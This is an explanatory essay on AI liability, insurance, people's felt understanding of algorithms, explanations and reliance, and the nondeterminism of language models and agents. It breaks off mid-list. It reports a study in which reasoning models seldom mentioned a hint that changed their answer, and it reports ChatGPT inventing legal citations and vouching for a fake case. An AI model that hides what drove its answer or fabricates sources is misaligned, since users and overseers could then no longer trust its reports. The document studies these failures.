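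The case is too limited to be the landmark of AI law that much of the commentary makes it. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a Canadian law firm's note, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to file them, so a better-prepared company might do better. Still, Rivers decided the case without needing to know what kind of program had produced the wrong answer.

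### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have been unwilling to let professionals blame AI tools for their errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He also held it against the two lawyers that they stood by the cases after the other side couldn't find them.

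In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a case in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The case was a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank. The solicitor said that his client had done the research. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator. It warned that in serious cases lawyers could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police.

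Such penalties haven't stopped the practice. By November 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court dealt with material invented by AI, many of them involving people without a lawyer. The comparison with a junior colleague helps to explain why. A partner who signs a trainee's brief is also responsible for it, but the partner is protected by the trainee's knowledge that inventing a case would end his career. ChatGPT had nothing at stake in the Avianca brief, so penalties could deter only the two people who signed it, and they didn't realise that they needed to check.

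### What insurers will cover

A firm can insure itself against a clerk's mistakes, and for years many ordinary business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI by the customer. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability cover. Whether a firm has lost cover therefore depends on its own policy.

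Insurers fear a fault shared by many copies of the same model more than an occasional expensive mistake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious payroll claim. If each firm has its own clerks, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all the firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of an update that causes a claim at every firm, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a year with a bad update. The long-run average is the same, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

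Other insurers now sell some or all of the cover that these exclusions remove. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than they did when it assessed them. Its policy could pay out if the share of a chatbot's answers that were correct fell from 95% to 85%. It might not pay out for one wrong answer about bereavement fares from a chatbot that was performing as expected. A professional's liability insurance is meant to cover that kind of single mistake.

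Insurance can also act as a control. Shapiro describes a disagreement over whether insurance makes people careless or whether insurers prevent this by setting standards, inspecting records and charging careless customers more. The AI Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, is betting that insurers can prevent carelessness. It has AI agents audited against a standard that it helped to write, and offers insurance for those that pass. Shapiro's question about who guards the guardians arises again, because a company that sells both the standard and the policy profits when its customers pass. Unlike most auditors, though, it also loses money if they pass and then fail.

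### Is there really an accountability gap?

One can reasonably conclude that no new law is needed, because the firm that deploys an AI model is already liable for what the model does. In an analysis of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from existing law, which already made companies liable for their pre-programmed tools. Judge Castel applied a rule that was decades older than ChatGPT. If an AI model underpays forty employees, their contracts still entitle them to the missing wages. Insurers' exclusions also support this view, since insurers would have less reason to exclude claims that nobody could win. The remaining problems are evidence and the price of insurance, which is hard to set because insurers have long records of clerks' mistakes but very short records of AI models' mistakes.

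This is mostly right for payroll, but vicarious liability leaves a gap elsewhere. If a travel agent's employee carelessly gives a customer the wrong fare, the customer only has to show that the employee was careless. The agency is liable even if it trained him well. An AI model can't be careless in the legal sense, so the customer may have to show that the company itself was careless, as Moffatt did. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win, and the customer would then bear a loss that the company would have borne if an employee had made the mistake. The Law Commission raised the possibility of such gaps in a 2025 discussion paper on AI.

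Who gets blamed within the firm also matters. When a clerk makes a mistake, his manager can say that she hired someone qualified and checked his work in the usual way, and he will bear some of the blame. If she gave the job to an AI model, she has nobody to share the blame with. Her reluctance to use one may therefore be rational even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerk and the firm's customers are fully protected.

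In these respects, AI models differ more from people than from spreadsheets. A spreadsheet has no career to lose either, and software licences normally limit what the vendor owes for a wrong result. But a wrong formula usually has an author, and anyone with the file can open it years later and find the same mistake in the same cell. With an AI model, the firm may have to show what somebody typed, which version answered and what it replied, and asking again may produce a different answer. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot, but the sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases had no equivalent. A firm that uses an AI model for payroll can avoid their problem by keeping its own copy of every request and reply.

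## Does understanding how a system works lead people to accept it?

People ride in lifts and take aspirin, though most of them couldn't say how either works. This doesn't fit well with a common explanation for resistance to AI, which is that people accept what they understand and nobody fully understands an AI model. Understanding may matter less than people suppose, or what matters may be whether they think they understand. For example, a payroll manager can't observe her clerk's thinking, so she relies on references, audits and second signatures. She may still feel that she understands him but not an AI model.

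### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain how everyday things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the mechanisms of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. In two of the studies, the fall was about half a standard deviation.

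Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she can. But when she thinks about a zip, she can picture the slider and the teeth, and may mistake that picture for knowing how the slider makes the teeth lock.

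Another source of confusion is that "understand" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mix up knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Similarly, a programmer who says she understands her compiler probably means she knows what her compiled program will do. People know roughly who the experts are and leave the details of how the parts work to them. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, calls this the division of cognitive labour.

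Training doesn't remove the illusion of understanding. According to Gaviria and Corredor, graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, though not everyday ones. So a computer science degree may lead someone to overestimate how well she can explain compilers.

The ratings may fall at least partly because trying to explain something lowers people's confidence in general, and not only because it exposes gaps in their knowledge of that thing, which is the usual interpretation. In three studies, Meyers et al. (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) found that people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. After struggling to explain a zip, for example, they gave lower ratings to their knowledge of how snow forms. The size of the fall is therefore only a rough guide to how wrong the original rating was.

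### Do people understand human decisions any better?

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) compares how well people think they understand decisions made by humans and by algorithms. In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online read about a human or an algorithm making a decision and rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the process. Half of them had to explain the process in detail before rating it.

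| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a prisoner will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Screening of video job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who hadn't tried to explain anything thought they understood the human much better, by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among those who had tried, the gap almost vanished for the judge but remained at 0.8 points for the recruiter. Some of that remaining gap may reflect real knowledge, since most adults have been to a job interview and some have conducted one. The researchers measured only how well people felt they understood, and didn't score the explanations for accuracy.

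Bonezzi and colleagues think people feel they understand a judge because they imagine how they would decide in the judge's place. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict who will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Participants told it was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, against 3.76 for those told it was difficult. The two groups hardly differed in how well they felt they understood the algorithm (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of one at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for people who hadn't done the exercise.

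Felt understanding also seems to affect trust, but other factors matter too. In an experiment in the supplement to *The Human Black-Box*, 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. They trusted the recruiter's decision more, by 4.05 to 2.88. A statistical analysis attributed 0.44 points of that gap to felt understanding and left 0.74 points unexplained. The 0.44 figure is uncertain because people might rate recruiters highly on both understanding and trust simply because they like them.

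A third group in this experiment first wrote about how they differed from a recruiter. They felt they understood the recruiter only slightly better than other participants felt they understood the algorithm (4.58 against 4.09), yet they trusted the recruiter a good deal more (3.63 against 2.88). Something besides understanding must explain the difference in trust, such as a belief that people are fairer or a dislike of being judged by a machine.

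### A little explanation goes a long way

Research on medical AI provides evidence about willingness to use a system, which is closer to acceptance than a rating of trust is. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. Trying to explain the process lowered the rating from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. People again overestimated their understanding of the human more, but most of the gap between the two ratings remained.

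In two more experiments, some participants saw a simple picture of the process. One picture showed the algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, people who saw no picture were 0.57 points less willing to use a service that relied on the algorithm than one that relied on a doctor, but the difference disappeared among people who saw a picture. In the other, seeing a picture reduced the difference from 1.08 points to 0.58.

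The researchers also placed two Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. One said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on the second about twice as often as the first (6.36% against 3.29%). People who clicked didn't necessarily use the app, and Google's software may have shown the two versions to different kinds of people. Still, the result suggests that a few words of explanation can affect behaviour outside a laboratory.

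The picture and the advertisement increased people's feeling of understanding, and that was enough to make them more willing to use the system. Neither showed how often the algorithm was wrong or enabled people to check a diagnosis or predict which moles the app would misdiagnose.

People can feel that they understand a system without reading an explanation of it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who merely believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt that they understood it better, and that this could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A company might therefore gain its customers' confidence by linking to an explanation that hardly any of them open. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly suggests that people may feel they already know whatever a search engine or an AI model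 could tell them.

### What changes when people can see inside a model?

To find out what real transparency does, researchers have to show people how a model works while keeping its output the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

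predicted price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + rate × floor area

Another version used eight facts, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants could see the numbers in the formula, and others saw only which facts went into a box marked "model". The researchers made both versions predict the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

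In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Before seeing each of the model's predictions, they guessed what it would be. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed best, so transparency made the model easier to predict when it was simple. But they didn't follow the model's predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a closed box. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 but could have missed a smaller one. Following the model more closely would generally have improved people's estimates, because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

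The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though one would expect them to notice the problem. Those who saw a formula that used only two facts about the apartment valued it at $1.48 million on average. For another oddly arranged apartment, seeing the formula made no such difference.

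Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible formula gave people too much to look at, so that they overlooked the strange apartment. Their later experiments support this. When a message warned participants that an apartment was unusual, those who could see the formula corrected the model as much as the others did. The disadvantage also disappeared in an experiment where people made their own estimate before seeing the model. That experiment measured reliance by the weight of advice:

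weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees the model predict $1.2 million and settles on $1.05 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Transparency also had no significant effect on this measure of how closely people followed the model.

The participants were members of the public, not estate agents, and their formula fit on one line. But spreadsheet users in the experiment by Galletta and others also did not find more errors when they could see the formulas. The manager with 480 cells of payroll might do better to write down a rough total before opening the sheet than to read every formula.

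### Trust, correct reliance and error detection

An explanation can make people trust a system more without making them better at using it. The evidence on trust is mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which explanations increased trust in some chatbots but made no difference to trust in recommendation systems and news services. Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system, as when users underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier that gave implausible explanations. In the paper's own experiment, explanations changed how predictable the system felt to users but not how predictable it actually was.

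Expertise may make people harder to satisfy. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten experts in machine learning use a tool that explains a model's predictions. The novices trusted it more, and the experts were more likely to find the explanations incomplete. This evidence is weak because the study had only 20 participants and no comparison group without explanations.

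Correct reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured it. They count seven in which the researchers' intervention improved correct reliance, five in which it reduced it and six with no clear effect. The count shows that interventions often failed to improve correct reliance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the interventions also included other changes to the advice.

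Many studies instead measure how many final answers people get right, which is easier. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Felix Haag, 2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with AI that explained its output, but the explanations weren't the main reason for the improvement. The apparent effect of the explanations also depended on the studies' risk of bias, while the type of explanation made little difference.

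Suppose, for example, that an AI model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user working alone would get 60 right. She accepts 70% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, and replaces the rest with her own. She will get about 74 right. Now suppose explanations lead her to accept 85% of its answers, again regardless of whether they are right. Her score rises to 77, so the explanations seem to help. But she now accepts 17 wrong answers instead of 14, and most of her gain over working alone came from the advice, not the explanations. If one wrong answer could kill a patient, the higher score might not justify accepting more of the model's wrong answers.

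### When language models explain themselves

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model more when it explained its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

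In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both help expose errors by giving readers something to check, even if they know nothing about how the model works. If a model stopped contradicting itself without becoming more accurate, readers would lose one of these warning signs.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes how this can add to a doctor's work when patients arrive convinced by a chatbot's polished explanation of a skin lesion. The doctor then has to talk them out of a wrong diagnosis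 as well as find the right one.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this gives users an incomplete view of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A user who read the reasoning in these cases would usually have found a plausible argument with no sign that the hint had affected the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

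Written reasoning can still help people check a model's answer, even if it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. A manager can verify a model's calculation that six overtime hours at £30 an hour come to £180, but she can't verify a paragraph on why one job applicant seems a better "fit" than another in the same way.

### Does AI face a double standard?

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years relied partly on a high-risk score from an algorithm called COMPAS. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret. Bonezzi and colleagues use his case to ask why algorithms should have to be explained when judges, recruiters and doctors often decide without explaining how.

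Their supplement measures how much more explanation people demand from algorithms than from humans. About 600 people read about a human or an algorithm that helped to sentence a thief, screened job applicants or diagnosed disease from scans, and rated how far it should have to explain itself on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.79 for a sentencing algorithm and 5.17 for a judge. The gap was wider in recruitment (5.66 against 4.73) and narrower in medicine (5.77 against 5.43). People would also like more explanation from humans than they usually get.

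In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that the higher standard is unrealistic and may rest on an inflated idea of how transparent people are. An experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supports them. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that algorithms should give the sort of reasons people give one another. A loan officer, for example, can say that an applicant's income is too low for the repayments without describing the brain activity behind the decision.

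This works well when the stated reason can be compared with a rule, as when the applicant looks up the bank's income threshold and sees whether she meets it. It works less well when the reason is only plausible, as with the models that left out the professor's hint. People have this fault too, as the stockings experiment showed, but that doesn't settle what standard a bank's software should meet. The bank can rerun an application with only the postcode changed and see whether the decision changes. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would remember the first application. If software is easier to examine than a person, it isn't necessarily unfair to ask more of it.

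Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and their argument applies particularly to automated transport. When a human driver misjudges a bend and crashes, his reasons may be enough for a court, and his mistake is little evidence of how others drive. But if a self-driving car makes that mistake, every car with the same software may repeat it. Engineers need to know which part failed, and learning that the software classified the road as straight won't tell them. The argument is strongest for systems that run as many identical copies, and weaker for a tool that one hospital uses for one purpose under a doctor's supervision.

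In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine is full of opaque decisions, and that where knowledge of causes is patchy, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound, but a 1989 trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths.

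London's argument depends on someone having measured the treatment's results in patients like those who will receive it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana and his colleagues later reported that one model, which used readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use a more accurate but unreadable model that might have learned the same error.

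Readability may be more useful to the people who approve a system than to those who use it every day. The pneumonia researchers knew some medicine and had time to study the rules before anyone relied on them. The buyers in the apartment experiments had to judge one price after another, which may be why seeing the formula made them worse at correcting errors.

Philosophers and doctors disagree about how far to insist on explainability in medical AI. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original data, or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement. It favours models that are readable by design over explanations added afterwards. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case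 against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

London's approach also leaves out the person being judged. Even with evidence that COMPAS is right about most defendants, Loomis would not know whether it was right about him. After a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, he discovered that one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score was wrong. He couldn't show how much the mistake mattered, because the company wouldn't reveal how the program weighted its questions. The company was protecting a trade secret, and nothing about the mathematics of COMPAS prevented an explanation. A court or legislature could forbid this kind of secrecy.

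## How much does it matter that AI models can answer the same request differently?

A scoring program such as COMPAS should give the same score each time someone enters the same answers, even if the company keeps its formula secret, while an AI model given the same timesheets twice may produce two different payslips. Some programmers think this difference is the main reason to trust compilers more than AI models. The variation mainly affects how much people can learn by testing a system, and doesn't by itself make any one answer more likely to be wrong. Engineers can remove some of it, but doing so has drawbacks.

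### Where the variation comes from

The best-known cause is sampling, the random choice of each token from the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. If *p* is a token's original probability and *T* is the temperature, the software uses

new probability = *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> ÷ (sum of *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> over all tokens)

At a temperature of zero, it simply picks the likeliest token.

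Suppose a model is about to write an employee's overtime pay. It assigns a probability of 75% to the right figure, £180, and 25% to a wrong one, £120. (This treats each figure as one token.) At a temperature of 1, the wrong figure will appear one time in four. At 0.5 the probabilities become 90% and 10%, and at zero the answer is always £180. But if the probabilities had been reversed, with 75% on the wrong figure, a temperature of zero would have made the model wrong every time. Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes mistakes repeatable but doesn't necessarily make them less frequent. It also removes variety, which people want when they ask for ten possible names for a café.

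Models often aren't deterministic even at a temperature of zero, which should make them so. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every answer.

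To save time, a company's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. When few requests are waiting, it may split one long sum among several processor cores so that none sits idle. When many are waiting, each core can do whole sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which the cores finish their work, a common explanation for the varying answers, plays no part when a model is answering requests. The server is strictly deterministic, since it would return exactly the same answers to exactly the same set of requests. But other customers' requests are part of its state, and a customer can't see or control them, so to her the answer seems to vary at random.

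The rounding differences are tiny, and they change the choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But every later token depends on the text so far, so one change can lead to many more. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large, freely downloadable model called Qwen3-235B to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. The count of 80 measures differences in wording, not how many of the answers contained mistakes.

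The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new version was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 with the deterministic version, or 42 after the company improved one part of it. The company had put little work into making the new version fast, so the slowdown could probably be reduced.

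Model updates are a third cause. They changed GPT-4's answers about prime numbers, for example, and adjusting the temperature setting can't prevent such changes. A user can avoid them by keeping to a fixed version or running a downloaded model on her own computers, but she then misses the improvements in newer versions.

Rewording a request can change the answer too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk. They had another model reword each task five ways without changing its meaning, much as one customer might write "end my plan" and another "cancel my subscription".

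Most of the leading models coped with the rewording on the airline tasks, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to run a different search. Oddly, the same models mostly coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random.

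Making a model deterministic doesn't solve this problem, because a reworded request is a different input. A firm could have its staff fill in a form that always produces the same wording. That works for invoices, but staff can then no longer ask in their own words, which is much of what people like about AI models.

### Two tools with the same error rate

Suppose a firm gets a monthly invoice from each of 200 suppliers, and the manager wants a tool to label each invoice as rent, printing, travel and so on. Tool A always mislabels the invoices from the same ten suppliers. Each time Tool B labels an invoice, it has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Both make about ten mistakes a month.

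In January the manager checks all 200 labels. With tool A, she finds the ten suppliers it gets wrong and writes a list of exceptions. As long as the suppliers and the tool stay the same, she will have no more mistakes. With tool B she also finds about ten mistakes, but they don't tell her which invoices will go wrong in February. A supplier that B labelled correctly in January has the same 5% chance of a mistake next time as any other. The chance of at least one mistake on that supplier in 20 more attempts is

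1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in an average month | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a mistake in 20 repeats, for a supplier it has labelled correctly once | 0% | 64% |
| Mistakes in February, after she corrects January's | 0 | 10 |
| Mistakes per month if she runs each invoice three times and takes the majority answer | 10 | 1 or 2 |

The last row of the table favours B. If B's mistakes are independent, at least two of three attempts will be wrong on fewer than 1% of invoices, and she can check the invoices where the attempts disagree. Running A three times doesn't help her find mistakes, because it gives the same wrong label each time. If nobody checks the labels, A may also do more harm. A payroll tool like A would underpay the same two employees out of forty every month, while one like B would spread its mistakes across the staff.

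Tool A's advantage depends on inputs repeating. When the firm takes on a new supplier, the manager can't predict whether A will label it correctly any better than she can for B, unless A's mistakes follow a pattern she can recognise, such as mislabelling invoices in Polish. Much office work consists of new inputs. The hours on the timesheets change every month, so a correct payslip in January doesn't guarantee a correct one in February, even with a deterministic tool. To predict A's mistakes on new inputs, she would have to understand the rule behind them, or at least test enough cases to guess it.

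For inputs that recur, she can get A's advantage from B by saving the labels she has checked. A saved list of 200 suppliers and their categories gives the same answer every time, whatever produced it. Asking an AI model to write a spreadsheet once, instead of asking for payslips every month, works the same way.

Variation also matters less as a tool gets better. If B failed only once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure in 20 repeats would be about 2%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, so its reliability would not need to be measured separately. But they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can still differ as much as A and B do.

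### How consistent are real agents?

AI agents fall somewhere between the two tools. To find out where, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their measure is

consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks

Tool A scores 1, because *p* is always either 0 or 1. Tool B, whose *p* is 0.95 on every task, scores 0.81. In an example from the paper, an airline agent approves the same refund request three times out of five and refuses it twice. An agent that succeeded three times out of five on every task would score 0.04, though it would be as accurate as one that always succeeded on the same 60% of tasks and always failed on the rest.

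The models' consistency was modest, and even the newest ones, from the first half of 2026, weren't reliably better than the older ones on both sets of tasks. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so sampling can't be the cause of the inconsistency in many of the models. Developers don't let users change the temperature of models that reason at length before answering. Small numerical differences may build up over the many steps an agent takes, and on GAIA the websites can change between attempts.

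Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. This doesn't matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit. The amount of computing the agents used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget for. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways of solving a problem.

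These results come from only two sets of tasks, each tested with one version of the agent software around the model. The airline set had just 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Still, the results suggest that when an agent succeeds at a task once, people have less reason to expect it to succeed again than they would with a spreadsheet.

### Is an AI model a kind of compiler?

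Unlike compilers, AI models are not deterministic. A model asked twice to "add error handling to this function" may check the input the first time and return error codes the second. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, cites this difference in rejecting a comparison that some enthusiasts for AI coding tools make between today's doubters and the assembly programmers who resisted C because it gave them less control. These enthusiasts say that developers will soon stop looking at code.

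The opposing view is that determinism is irrelevant. On this view, AI models differ from compilers because people give them vague requests and nothing guarantees that the code preserves the request's meaning. Trail of Bits also makes these two points, and its examples support them better than they support its point about determinism.

In one example, the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a short C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three models returned the same code, but the author considers the translation subtly wrong. If the number is already the largest that C's integer type can hold, C leaves the result undefined, whereas Python returns a larger number.

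It is debatable whether that is a mistake, because the Python version does nothing that the C standard rules out. It would be wrong only if the original programmer relied on her own compiler's behaviour, such as wrapping round to a negative number. The author points out that a model couldn't know this from the code. The request looked exact but omitted this information, and running the models again wouldn't have supplied it.

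His other example concerns Vendetect, a program he wrote to find copied code. It crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, and submitted a detailed bug report and a long rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect now found nothing and failed its tests. The user's files turned out to include two whose names differed only in capitalization, which his Mac treated as the same name. A deterministic model with the same information could have made the same wrong diagnosis, and would have repeated it for everyone who sent the same request.

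A deterministic AI model can still translate code incorrectly. In C, dividing the whole number −7 by 2 gives −3, because C drops the fraction. Python's operator for whole-number division rounds down, so it gives −4. Suppose engineers have removed every source of variation from a model, and it always translates C's division into Python's. The translation will be wrong for many negative numbers. The error isn't due to a vague request, since the C standard says exactly what the answer should be. The model lacks only a guarantee that its output will mean the same as its input, which a compiler's developers aim to provide.

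Suppose a different translator picks at random from a thousand correct Python programs. Its output would usually differ from one run to the next, but programmers would have little reason to mind, just as they long put up with compiled files that differed slightly on each run. A guarantee that the translator preserves meaning therefore matters more than determinism.

Determinism does matter if programmers want to treat the request as their source code. A programmer who changes one line of C can recompile and throw away the old machine code, because she can count on the rest of the program to behave as before. If she changes one line of a request and an AI model writes a whole new program, she has to repeat all her earlier tests. Removing sampling and batching effects would help her only when she sent the same request again, because even a deterministic model might answer an edited request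 with a very different program. Programmers who use AI models therefore have good reason to keep the code and not just the request. They can test the code like any other program, and most code is deterministic even if the model that wrote it isn't.

Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's code like code from a junior developer who has never seen the project. For the longer term, it wants tools that can prove a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour. Such tools would do for AI-written code roughly what CompCert's proof does for compiled code, but someone would first have to specify that behaviour.

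### Do people notice when a system becomes less predictable?

People could object to an AI model's variation only in principle, because they know about it, or because they have noticed it in use. Schuff and colleagues provide some evidence that people don't always notice. They divide felt predictability into three facets:

- Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system's behaviour to predict it.
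- Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently and not at random.
- Effective predictability is the overall feeling that one can tell what the system will do.

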